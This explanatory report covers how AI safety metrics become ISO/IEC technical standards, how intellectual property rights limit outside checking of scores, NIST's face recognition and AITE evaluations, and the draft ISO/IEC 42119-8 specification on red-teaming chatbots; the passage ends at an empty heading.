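# How AI safety metrics become technical standards, and how intellectual property affects independent validation

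## How a measurement becomes a standard, and what can be owned in it

AI safety metrics measure how often, or how badly, an AI system does something that its makers, users or regulators want it to avoid. One of the simplest is the violation rate, the share of test questions to which a model gives a harmful answer. Developers report such numbers when they release a model, and buyers and governments use them to compare products. Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare unless the laboratories measure in the same way, and a technical standard is the usual way to get them to do that.

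Some metrics become standards when a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), writes them into a document and votes to adopt it under an agreed procedure. Others become standards through widespread use, when so many developers and researchers use one measure that a newcomer has little choice but to use it too. In either case, someone may own something a tester needs. The method may be patented, the questions may be copyrighted, or a company may keep the grading program secret. Such ownership matters most for independent validation, in which someone outside the owner's control checks whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure, or whether a reported score is right.

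### Metrics, benchmarks, standards and laws

A metric is a rule that turns observations of an AI system into a number. For example, "violating answers divided by all answers" is a metric. To apply it, a tester also needs questions to put to the system, a grader (a person, a program or another model) to decide which answers count as violations, and a procedure that specifies details such as how many times to ask each question. The metric and these other parts make up a benchmark. Two benchmarks can use the same metric and still give the same model very different scores, because one has harder questions or a stricter grader.

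People who write standards use the word "standard" narrowly. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates standards from the voluntary guidelines that government agencies publish. It uses ISO's definition of a standard as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A document that meets this definition is a formal standard, while a de facto standard is in common and repeated use without that approval.

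Law differs from both because it binds people who never agreed to it. A formal standard binds nobody by itself. The patent policy that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) shares with ISO describes their documents as "non-binding". A standard gains force when a statute refers to it, when a government buys only from suppliers that follow it, or when two companies write it into a contract.

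*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes five layers, from general to specific: laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and metrics, and certification. For example, a law may require an AI system to be fair. A standard then specifies what fairness requires, a procedure sets out how to assess it, a tool measures it, and a certifier confirms the result. The framework assigns standards and procedures to standards organisations, and tools and metrics to academia, researchers and industry. Much of the trouble over ownership arises because the tools and metrics often come from people with no duty to share them.

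Sources disagree about how far down these layers formal standards reach. ISO's *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance* says international standards set out metrics and benchmarks, whereas MLCommons, an industry consortium with its own safety benchmark, says ISO sets objectives that benchmark organisations then turn into metrics. The work of SC 42, the joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that does much of the work on AI standards, partly supports both views. NIST lists SC 42 projects on metrics for classification and for language tasks, and a series on testing AI, but none of the listed projects is a set of safety questions. NIST also ranks testing methods and metrics among the topics ready for standardisation now, and test datasets among those that need more scientific work first. A formal standard is therefore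 more likely to fix a formula and a method than the questions, which stay with whoever wrote them.

### NIST, ISO and IEC

NIST is the measurement laboratory of the US government, and has tested fingerprint systems since the 1960s. Elham Tabassi, then head of its trustworthy AI programme, called it a "non-regulatory agency" in her 2023 testimony to Congress, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*. Companies may follow or ignore the guidance it publishes, including its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. Even so, the National Law Review, a legal news site, expects NIST's planned guidelines for AI agents to become de facto standards without being legally binding, and NIST points out that formal standards already refer to its risk framework.

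In the American system, government agencies are one of many groups that take part in standards work. NIST sends experts and comments to SC 42 like other interested parties. To speed up standards development, it is also trying out what it calls "zero drafts". NIST writes a first text with public comment, then submits it to a standards body, which takes over the text from there.

National standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution or Standards Australia, are the members of ISO and IEC and cast the votes. Companies have no vote, but their employees can take part as experts if a national body nominates them. ISO asks these experts to act independently, not as delegates of their country. Non-profit associations can obtain "liaison" status, which lets them comment and send people to the drafting groups but not vote.

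### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC Directives (2026) set out the procedure. The current edition, which took effect on 5 October 2026, is the first to give both organisations a single set of rules.

A national body, a committee, the ISO or IEC leadership and some liaison organisations can propose a project, so a company that wants its metric standardised has to persuade one of them. The committee's participating members, the national bodies that have signed up to take an active part, normally have 12 weeks to vote on the proposal. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four of the members in favour must name experts to do the work, or five if the committee has 17 or more participating members. Subjects that are not yet mature can first go through a preliminary stage, which lapses after 24 months without a proposal.

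The experts then meet as a working group and write a working draft. A fairly small number of people therefore make the first choice of what to measure and how.

Once the group agrees, its text goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. Members have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair decides when there is consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement marked by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Consensus does not require unanimity, so a determined opponent has a right to be heard but cannot veto the draft. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.

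At the enquiry stage, every national body has 12 weeks to vote, and the draft must pass two tests. At least two-thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical reasons do not count. Suppose 30 participating members vote 21 for and 9 against, and 15 other national bodies vote 12 for and 3 against. The draft passes the first test, with 70% of participating members' votes in favour, but fails the second, because 12 of all 45 votes, or 27%, are against.

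A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If it needs changes, the national bodies normally vote again for six weeks on a final draft, under the same two tests, and nobody can alter the technical content after that. ISO tracks the stages with numeric codes, including 10 for the proposal, 20 for the working draft, 30 for the committee draft and 40 for the enquiry. A project at 40.20 has just gone out for its enquiry vote.

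The ballots and comment period normally take 38 weeks, excluding drafting, or 20 weeks with every permitted short cut. ISO automatically cancels a project that is not approved within 36 months, although an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year (ISO, 2026). This is slow for AI, because a model that was new when the experts began may be off the market when the standard appears. Drafting groups therefore have another reason to standardise a general method and leave out questions that will become outdated.

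ISO and IEC also publish documents that need less agreement. ISO says that Technical Specifications cover work still under technical development, and that Technical Reports provide information without setting requirements. The table gives the rules in the Directives.

| Document | What it can contain | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Requirements | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
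| Technical Specification | Requirements, usually on a subject still under development | Two-thirds of participating members' votes |
| Publicly Available Specification | Requirements that meet an urgent need; lasts six years at most | More than half of participating members' votes |
| Technical Report | Information only | More than half of participating members' votes |

A Technical Report contains no requirements, recommendations or permissions, so nobody can comply with one, and a company's claim to have tested its model "in line with" one means very little. A company can claim compliance with a Technical Specification, but a committee may publish competing specifications with different solutions, as long as none conflicts with an International Standard. Metrics have already been published as Technical Specifications. Agarwal and Nene cite one from 2022, ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how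 well machine learning systems perform classification, and NIST lists a project under the same number that also covers regression, clustering and recommendation.

The owner of an existing benchmark can seek quick adoption by ISO/IEC through a Publicly Available Specification. A committee can adopt an outside organisation's published document in this form by a simple majority in an eight-week ballot.

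### What each kind of right protects

Patents, copyright, trade secrets, trademarks and contracts restrict different acts, though people often group them together as "intellectual property" and treat them as one obstacle to testing. A tester who is free of one may still be restricted by another.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date. The owner can stop a tester from running a patented method, even if the tester thought of it independently. US courts allow very little room for unlicensed experiments, while many European countries let researchers experiment on the invention itself. In return, the owner must publicly describe the invention, so outsiders can at least read how a patented test works. Neither US nor European law grants patents on a mathematical formula as such, but a technical process that applies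 one may qualify.

Copyright covers the wording of a text, the code of a program and the selection of items in a collection, but not the ideas or methods in them. A tester can therefore carry out a test from a copyrighted description, but may need a licence to post the questions online or adapt the grader's code. EU law adds a separate right in databases that took substantial investment to compile. This right can restrict copying a large part of a question set even if each question is too short for copyright.

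Formal standards are under copyright too. ISO and IEC own the copyright in theirs and charge for most of them, although courts in the US and the EU have limited that right where a standard has become part of the law. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, contributors to a standard keep the right to exploit their original text elsewhere, so a company could let ISO print its sample questions and go on selling them.

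Trade secret law protects valuable information for as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It forbids obtaining the information through theft or breach of confidence, and publishing information obtained that way. Working the information out independently is lawful. For a tester, though, the main obstacle is practical, because the material is hidden and testers have no general right to see it.

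Trademarks protect names and logos that identify where a product comes from. The owner of a benchmark's name can stop a tester from presenting its own results as official ones. Trademark law does not stop anyone from running the same test under a different name, or from using the name to refer truthfully to the owner's benchmark.

Contracts differ from the other rights because they bind only the people who accept them. They can forbid those people from doing almost anything the other rights would allow, such as publishing a score, reverse engineering a grader, or sending a model large numbers of automated questions. Testers who use a model through a company's online service have usually accepted a contract before they start testing.

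### Patents inside a standard

A patent becomes more powerful when a standard prescribes the patented method, because everyone who follows the standard then needs the owner's permission and can no longer choose another method. The owner can therefore charge for access to a widely used standard as well as for the invention. A patent that nobody can avoid while following a standard is called a standard-essential patent.

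ISO, IEC and ITU deal with the problem through a common patent policy. Anyone who takes part in drafting should disclose, from the outset, any patent they know of that might matter, whether their own or someone else's. The patent holder must then file a written declaration. ITU gives three choices in its text of the policy:

- The holder will negotiate licences free of charge, without discrimination and on reasonable terms.
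- The holder will negotiate licences without discrimination and on reasonable terms, and may ask for payment.
- The holder will do neither. The standard must then leave out every provision that depends on the patent.

Lawyers call the terms in the second choice FRAND (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory), although the word "fair" does not appear in the policy itself. IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, has its own patent rules.

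ITU/ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for Implementation of the Common Patent Policy* (2018) explain that when a patent holder offers to license "free of charge", this rules out only payment. The holder may still require a signed agreement that limits, for example, the field in which the licensee can use the invention. The holder may also license only those who will license their own essential patents for the same standard in return. The declaration form states that it "does not represent an actual grant of a license", so a tester still has to ask for one and negotiate.

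A holder who has promised licences, however, cannot easily withdraw that promise. A later declaration can replace an earlier one only if its terms are more generous, and a holder who sells the patent must bind the buyer to the promise. The organisations revised the guidelines in 2022, but ITU's *Record of revisions to the Patent Policy, the Forms and the Guidelines* attributes the update to changes in the provisions specific to ISO and IEC, so these common rules remain in place.

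The system relies heavily on good faith. Participants have no duty to search for patents. The three organisations do not judge whether a patent is valid or truly essential, and they take no part in talks about price. ISO publishes a list of the declarations it receives and warns that it does not verify them. If a patent is discovered after publication and its owner will not license it on reasonable terms, ISO/IEC send the document back to the committee, by which time companies may have built products around the standard.

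FRAND terms suit manufacturers better than testers. A company that sells a million devices can treat a reasonable royalty as a business cost, but a university group that wants to run a patented test once to criticise it may find even negotiating the licence too burdensome. The licence also covers only implementations of the standard, so it may not cover a researcher who changes the method to see whether it still works.

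The policy covers only patents and similar rights in inventions, which is its largest gap for AI testing. Someone who holds copyright in test questions, or who keeps a grader secret, has no declaration to file under it.

### Checking a violation rate of 2%

In a hypothetical benchmark, a chatbot answers 1,000 questions. The grader marks 20 answers as violations, and the developer advertises a violation rate of 2%. An outsider who doubts the figure can check it in three ways.

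The easiest check is to recompute the score. Anyone with the 1,000 answers and the grader's verdicts can count the 20 the grader flagged and divide by 1,000. This would catch an arithmetic error or a developer who quietly dropped the worst answers from the total, but it would not catch mistakes in the grader's verdicts.

The outsider can also run the same benchmark on the same system again and score the new answers. This shows whether the result holds up, and whether the model on sale behaves like the one the developer tested. The second score will rarely match the first exactly. If the questions are a random sample of the requests that matter, 20 violations in 1,000 answers are consistent with an underlying rate of about 1.3% to 3.1%, at 95% confidence. A retest that found 26 violations would not refute the advertised figure.

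Neither check shows whether the metric measures what it is supposed to measure. The benchmark may ask questions that no real user would ask, or the grader may mistake polite refusals for violations. To find out, someone has to compare the benchmark with outside evidence, such as the judgement of people who read the answers, or records of harm in actual use.

How many of these checks an outsider can make depends on who controls each part of the benchmark.

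Intellectual property restricts the formula least. It is a simple ratio, which copyright does not cover and no patent could claim by itself, and the developer gave up any secrecy by publishing it. But the outsider needs the graded answers to use the formula, and if the developer keeps them confidential, the outsider cannot even recompute the 2%.

The questions may be under copyright, and if their owner withholds them they are probably a trade secret as well. Owners have a sound reason to withhold them, because developers can train a model on published questions, which improves its score without making it safer. An outsider can rerun the whole test if the questions are published and the licence allows it, but if they are hidden, the outsider can only write new ones to the same description. If the new questions produce a rate of 5%, they may be harder than the originals, or the developer may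 have tuned the model to the originals, and the outsider can't tell which from the rate alone. The owner could settle this by letting an auditor see the questions under a confidentiality agreement, but then the owner chooses the auditor.

The grader deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because when violations are rare a small error in grading can swamp the result. Let *v* be the true violation rate, *s* the share of real violations that the grader catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate *r* is then

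*r* = *s* × *v* + *f* × (1 − *v*), which gives *v* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

A grader that flags 20 of 1,000 answers gives a reported violation rate of 2%, but the true rate depends on the grader's errors. If it catches 80% of real violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the true rate is about 1.3%, and roughly half of the flags are false alarms. If it catches only half of the violations and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 4%. Copyright can cover the grader's code, trade secret law can cover its internal workings, and the terms of the service that runs it can forbid reverse engineering. None of these stops people from grading the answers by hand if they can get them. Reading the 20 flagged answers would expose the false alarms in an afternoon, but finding the missed violations would require searching the other 980.

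The benchmark's name can be a trademark. The outsider can still use the name to say that the developer's 2% score looks too low, and can publish a different figure. But putting the benchmark's logo on that figure, or calling it an official score, risks a lawsuit. The check is just as valid without the logo or the official label, but it may reach fewer buyers because they look for the name they know.

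A patent could restrict use of the test method. For example, a benchmark might use a patented process that rewrites each question until the chatbot complies. Copyright in the manual would not stop an outsider from following its steps, but the patent could. If the process is part of an ISO standard and its owner has promised licences, the outsider can apply for one. If the benchmark became a standard only because everyone uses it, no policy obliges the owner to respond to a licence request.

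## How face recognition tests at NIST became an ISO standard

Face recognition software estimates whether two photographs show the same person. NIST measures how often the software is wrong by running companies' secret software on photographs that NIST also keeps secret, and it publishes the scores. It also reports how much the error rates differ between groups of people. In October 2024, ISO and IEC published a standard that includes two of the measures NIST uses to compare those groups.

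### False matches and false non-matches

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face. It then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system treats any pair that scores at or above it as the same person.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that score below it.

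Suppose a tester sets the threshold at 0.60 and compares the photographs in 1,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs. If 20 of the same-person pairs score below 0.60, the false non-match rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. If 50 of the different-person pairs score 0.60 or more, the false match rate is 50/100,000, or 0.05%. Raising the threshold to 0.70 might cut the false matches to 10 (0.01%) but raise the false non-matches to 35 (3.5%). A company can lower either rate by moving the threshold, so one rate means little without the other.

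Searching a whole database for a face is harder than comparing two photographs, because the software must give a low score to everyone except the right person. The search counterpart of the false match rate is the false positive identification rate. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines it as the share of searches for people not in the database that still return someone. If the software compared the photograph with each entry separately, a false match rate of one in a million would lead about 30% of such searches to return at least one wrong person from a database of 350,000 people.

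### How NIST tests software without seeing its code

NIST ran its tests for years as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). In 2023 it moved the recognition tests into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), and NIST left the procedures for taking part unchanged. A test of software that compares pairs of photographs goes as follows:

1. The company signs a participation agreement. It cannot take part anonymously, and it accepts that NIST will publish all its results under its name. It can withdraw without leaving a trace only until NIST receives the software.
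2. The company sends NIST an encrypted copy of its software in compiled form, meaning machine instructions that a computer can run but people cannot easily read. The software must fit a published interface, with functions to load its settings, turn a photograph into a template and compare two templates.
3. The company and NIST both run the software on the same few images and check that the outputs are identical. This shows that NIST's copy works properly, but not that it is accurate.
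4. NIST times the software. A template should typically take no more than 1.5 seconds, and a comparison no more than a tenth of a millisecond.
5. NIST feeds in photographs the company has never seen, stores the templates that come out, and collects a similarity score for each comparison. Because NIST has a record of who is in each photograph, it can count the errors at any threshold.
6. NIST publishes the results beside those of other developers.

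To test an algorithm, NIST needs only the photographs that go in and the scores that come out. It doesn't need the source code or the training data, and it can store templates without being able to interpret them. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) leaves the template format entirely to the developer.

Someone could still extract trade secrets from compiled software by reverse engineering it, so the company also relies on a contract to protect them. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) commits the agency to protect the software as confidential business information, to use it only for the test and for correcting errors in earlier runs, and to give it to nobody else without written permission.

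NIST protects its photographs just as carefully. The software may not learn from them or contact any outside computer. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) warns that NIST will stop all of an organisation's tests and delete its reports if its software tries to do either. A developer can submit new software only once every four months. This limit saves computing time and slows down developers who might use repeated scores to tune their software to the hidden photographs.

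Grading face recognition is much easier than grading a chatbot's answers, because nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. But the records contain some errors. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, traces some high scores between supposedly different people to records that list one person under two identities, and others to twins and siblings.

### The 2019 study of demographic differences

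A single false match rate can hide large differences between groups. In the example above, the 100,000 different-person pairs might include 50,000 from each of two groups, with 10 false matches in one group and 40 in the other. The overall rate would still be 0.05%, but the groups' rates would be 0.02% and 0.08%.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (NISTIR 8280), looked for such differences in 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots were labelled with the person's race. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where country of birth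 is a reasonable proxy for race.

False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also two to five times as common in women as in men, and more common in children and the elderly than in middle-aged adults.

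Not every algorithm had large gaps. Some that search databases showed no detectable difference in false positives, and several developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. The Chinese results suggest that the mix of faces in the training data matters, but the study did not test for causes.

Grother and colleagues also criticised most academic studies for comparing groups' false negative rates at a fixed false positive rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. Real systems nearly always use one threshold for everyone, so this method hides the largest differences. The researchers instead used one threshold for each algorithm and reported both error rates.

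### What the current results show

NIST still runs the tests, and recent results show that differences in error rates between demographic groups vary widely by algorithm. In NIST's late 2025 results for face searches, one algorithm's false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times its rate for East European women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than about three times the rate for East European women.

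The makeup of the database explains part of the 200-fold gap. It holds photographs of 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 East European women, so an East Asian woman has about 3.4 times as many chances of matching someone from her own group. If most false matches happen within a group, dividing by 3.4 to correct for this still leaves a roughly 60-fold gap. NIST warns that these search figures do not apply to other databases.

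Comparisons of two photographs avoid this complication. In June 2026 Grother presented results for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics, tested on men aged 20 to 35 with the same threshold worldwide. It falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men from Eastern Europe and about one in 1,550 pairs from West Africa, a rate roughly 15 times as high.

### From NIST's reports to ISO/IEC 19795-10

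NIST's *FRTE Demographics* divides people by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, giving 50 false match rates for each algorithm. Buyers who want to compare algorithms need a way to summarise these rates. NIST published a report on summary measures in July 2022, and two of the measures it describes are now in the ISO/IEC standard.

One measure divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For *n* groups with error rates *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, it is

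*M* = max(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) / (*e*₁ × … × *e*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

With the two rates above, 0.02% and 0.08%, the geometric mean is 0.04% and *M* is 2. If all groups had the same rate, *M* would be 1. The formula fails if any group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero. A tester therefore needs enough photographs to observe some errors in every group.

The other measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and approaches 1 as the rates become more unequal.

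NIST had influenced ISO standards before these two measures. ISO/IEC 19795-1, the general standard for testing biometric systems (systems that recognise people by their bodies or behaviour), already included some of NIST's test methods and metrics. Grother and colleagues, in turn, took the term "demographic differential" for their 2019 study from a draft ISO technical report. They also thanked Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard of the Maryland Test Facility for detailed discussions. According to Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*, Sirotin and Howard later co-edited the new standard. A small group of specialists therefore shaped both NIST's reports and the ISO text.

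ISO/IEC 19795-10 took just over four years to develop. DIN's *Information technology*, a project record from the German national standards body, dates the start of the work to August 2020 and a draft standard to September 2023. The final version appeared in October 2024.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024) requires testers to write a plan before they start. The plan must name the groups and error measures, the size of difference that matters, and the number of people or photographs needed. Testers must determine each person's sex from the person's own report or a DNA test, and document how they did so. They should not guess someone's group from the photograph under test, because a distorted lens, for example, could affect both the guess and the recognition score. They must also report any differences between the test conditions and the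 conditions in which the system will operate.

Testers can express a gap between two groups as a difference or as a ratio, and the choice can change how serious it looks. Error rates of 0.001% and 0.1% differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the second is 100 times the first.

The standard sets no limit on how large a gap may be, leaving that to regulators and buyers. A test that finds a 200-fold gap can conform as long as the testers plan, run and report it properly. A buyer who sees "Tested to ISO/IEC 19795-10" can therefore conclude that someone measured the gap by an agreed method, but not that the gap is small.

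Intellectual property does little to stop outsiders from using the method. When the standard came out, ISO and IEC had received no notice of any patent needed to follow it. The 25-page text costs 135 Swiss francs from ISO/IEC, but NIST explains both summary measures in a free report. Testers can work without detailed knowledge of the algorithm, but they need a copy of the software and a large collection of photographs with reliable records of who is in them, neither of which comes with the standard. According to DIN, a revision has been under way since January 2025.

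### AITE extends sealed tests to other AI models

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the same approach to vision-language models. These models take in images and text and answer in text. NIST (2026) describes AITE as a neutral third party that tests models on data their developers have not seen. AILuminate, an industry benchmark, similarly tests chatbots with hidden questions.

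Outsiders can contribute tests to AITE as well as models. A laboratory with unpublished data can submit it with a task, and NIST measures how well models perform the task. NIST chooses the photographs and measures for its face recognition tests, whereas data providers help decide what to test in AITE, so the quality of an AITE test also depends on how carefully they labelled their data.

The three initial tasks appear below with the scores of the one example model on NIST's *AITE Test Results* page. Lower scores are better.

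| Task | What the model must do | Trials | Measure | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Judge whether an electrical diagram shows no quantum dot, one or two | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 |
| Human genome variant curation | Decide whether all the listed genetic variants are correct, given an image of part of a genome | 10,000 | Average of the false alarm and miss rates | 0.56 |
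| Public safety event recognition | Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted combination of the false alarm and miss rates | 0.07 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5 on the genome task, so the example model did slightly worse than chance. None of the three tasks measures whether a model behaves safely, and even the public safety task tests only whether a model can recognise an emergency. AITE is relevant to safety metrics because its method could also work for a sealed set of dangerous requests.

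Everyone who submits a model or data must accept a participation agreement and the evaluation rules. NIST promises in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified. It publishes the results, including the name of each model and the organisation behind it, the task, dataset, measure, score and statistical uncertainty.

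NIST plans four phases. It will first add very few tests and models while it works out its procedures, then widen the range of tasks, then add large numbers of tests and models, and finally keep expanding as needs change. It hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and automate the whole process. Until then, it warns, people should not expect a model's scores to predict its performance on new data or tasks.

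### Limits of a sealed test

Both programmes are voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad score can stay away, and the public then learns nothing about its software. NIST does not certify products or recommend them to buyers.

The software that NIST tests may also differ from the software a company sells. The face recognition agreement requires a stable version, but that version need not be on sale. A customer may run an old version while the vendor advertises the score of a new one. This matters because old and new algorithms can differ greatly in accuracy. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) reports that false rejections fell from 28% for an early algorithm to less than 0.2% for a recent one, with the threshold set to allow one false match in a million.

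Even the right version of an algorithm can perform much worse in a shop than in a laboratory. The 2019 study used no surveillance video or photographs from the internet. Grother warned in a 2026 presentation that very low-resolution images can cause false matches. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, and noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Grother and colleagues had advised operators in 2019 to test their algorithm on their own images, perhaps with a testing laboratory's help.

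NIST can check a company's claims independently, but outsiders have to trust NIST's data because they cannot inspect its test photographs, which include mugshots and visa pictures of real people. A university can apply the same formulas to its own photographs, but as with newly written questions for a chatbot, a different result would not show that NIST's figure is wrong.

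## The ISO/IEC 42119 standards for testing generative AI

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, is writing ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a specification for testing chatbots. The committee plans to describe how to run a safety test and let others set the pass mark. Nobody has a way to measure chatbot safety that is as settled as the methods for measuring face recognition errors. NIST had measured those errors for years before ISO and IEC published a standard that included NIST's summary measures.

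The specification is part 8 of a series called *Testing of AI*. Part 2, published in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), adapts an older family of software-testing standards to AI and says testers should choose techniques according to risk. Part 3 covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its purpose). Part 8 will cover generative systems that take text and answer in text, such as chatbots and coding assistants.

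### A project approved before its announcement

National bodies voted on the proposal for part 8 in a ballot that closed on 10 June 2025. ISO/IEC opened the project on 12 September and gave it to a working group that SC 42 shares with SC 7, the committee for software and systems engineering.

Singapore made its announcement seven months later, while hosting SC 42's plenary meeting. In Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release of 20 April, two government agencies presented part 8 as a new proposal and the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. The committee's members had already voted on it ten months earlier. Part 8 will, however, be a Technical Specification, which needs less agreement than a full International Standard.

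In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed the project at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, with a note that the working group had prepared a draft. The status had not changed by July. If ISO counts its 36-month limit from September 2025, the group has until September 2028 to finish.

Singapore based the proposal on three of its own projects. The AI Verify Toolkit is software for testing AI models, and a "starter kit" gives guidance on testing applications built on language models. In the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, companies try out testing on real applications. *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reports that the toolkit and sandbox supply practical lessons for standards writers. The proposal also cites two open-source testing tools, Moonshot from Singapore and Inspect from Britain, as examples of current practice, so testers would not have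 to use either.

### What part 8 covers

The proposal ISO/IEC circulated for the ballot describes two main ways to test a system. In benchmarking, the tester scores answers against a target or criteria fixed in advance. In red teaming, people or other models write prompts intended to make the system fail, and change their approach as they learn what works. The drafters treat the two as complementary and want to explain the strengths and limits of each.

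Part 8 will cover only red-team attacks made through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the model's outputs. It will also explain how to analyse, interpret and document results.

No public draft of part 8 includes a metric or a pass mark. According to the proposal, the text will be a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" and will not directly give quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. The working group's own draft is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group has kept to that plan.

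Part 8 could still require a metric indirectly. The drafters intend to rely on ISO/IEC 23282, another SC 42 project, which covers the evaluation of systems that process language. If part 8 requires testers to follow a passage of that document, any formula in the passage becomes a requirement of part 8 as well.

The missing number of prompts could matter a great deal. Suppose that one in 1,000 prompts a red team might write gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. A team that tries 100 prompts at random has about a 10% chance of finding a failure, while a team that tries 10,000 is almost certain to find one. The first team would probably report no failures, even if both teams followed the same procedure. Singapore's agencies expect part 8 to make results more comparable, but for red teaming this will depend on whether testers have to disclose how many prompts they tried.

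Outsiders could follow such a procedure with their own prompts, but a standard that only describes a procedure does not require a developer to publish the prompts and answers behind a reported result.

### Precision and recall in ISO/IEC TS 4213

SC 42 has been much more specific about classifiers, programs that sort things into categories. ISO/IEC TS 4213 sets out formulas for measuring how well they do it. Two of the most common measures are precision, the share of flagged items that the classifier was right to flag, and recall, the share of items it should have flagged that it did flag:

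precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless messages | 20 | 930 |

Precision is 40/60, or 67%, and recall is 40/50, or 80%. The filter classifies 970 of the 1,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 97%, but a filter that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 95% and a recall of zero. Agreed formulas stop two laboratories from calculating recall in different ways, but someone still has to decide whether missed harm or false alarms matter more.

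A standard can specify these formulas because they need only counts of right and wrong answers, in cases where the right answer is known. The same formula for recall works for detecting spam and detecting tumours, and it will still work in ten years.

A chatbot's violation rate has an even simpler formula, but deciding what counts as a violation is difficult. Advice about drug doses might be acceptable from a hospital's chatbot but not from a toy, and countries disagree about which political or sexual content is harmful. A committee would therefore have to agree on questions and grading rules as well as the formula, and developers could train their models on any questions it published.

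Systems also differ too much for a single threshold. In a separate specification on evaluating AI quality, ISO/IEC gave no exact metrics or thresholds because they "vary depending on the nature of each system". This is reasonable, but it gives a lot of freedom to whoever runs the test. A developer could choose easy questions and a lenient grader, document both choices, and still follow the procedure.

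### Graded benchmarking in TR 42106

One response to these differences is to require more testing of systems that can do more harm. The ISO/IEC Technical Report TR 42106 (2026) examines whether this approach, called "differentiated benchmarking", is feasible. It compares two uses of AI to estimate people's disposable income. An advertiser uses a simple statistical model to choose which advertisements to show, while a bank uses a large neural network to decide who gets a housing loan. The bank's system is more complex and can do more harm, so the bank might have to test more qualities or meet stricter targets.

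SC 42's experts set out the reasoning in a committee draft from ISO/IEC (2024). They proposed "levels of specification", each with a list of benchmarks for systems with a given potential for harm. They acknowledged that because potential for harm varies continuously, any boundary between levels could be arbitrary, and a developer whose system falls just below one would avoid the stricter tests.

The draft also criticised the available metrics. Most measure whether a system does its task, but not qualities such as reliability, usability and security. Even a metric of task performance can mislead when it weights all errors equally. The experts gave the example of a driverless car's object-recognition software, which developers often score by averaging its precision over all types of object. If the software scores 95% on nine types, including street signs, but 50% on pedestrians, the average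 is still 90.5%.

In another example, an organisation worried that a program recommending training courses to about 120,000 employees might be biased. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, contained guidance to assess the effects on individuals and groups, but no benchmark for doing so, such as the program's precision for each group.

The final report of July 2026 still covers levels of specification and includes sample levels, but as a Technical Report it cannot require anyone to use them.

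### Benchmarks cited as examples

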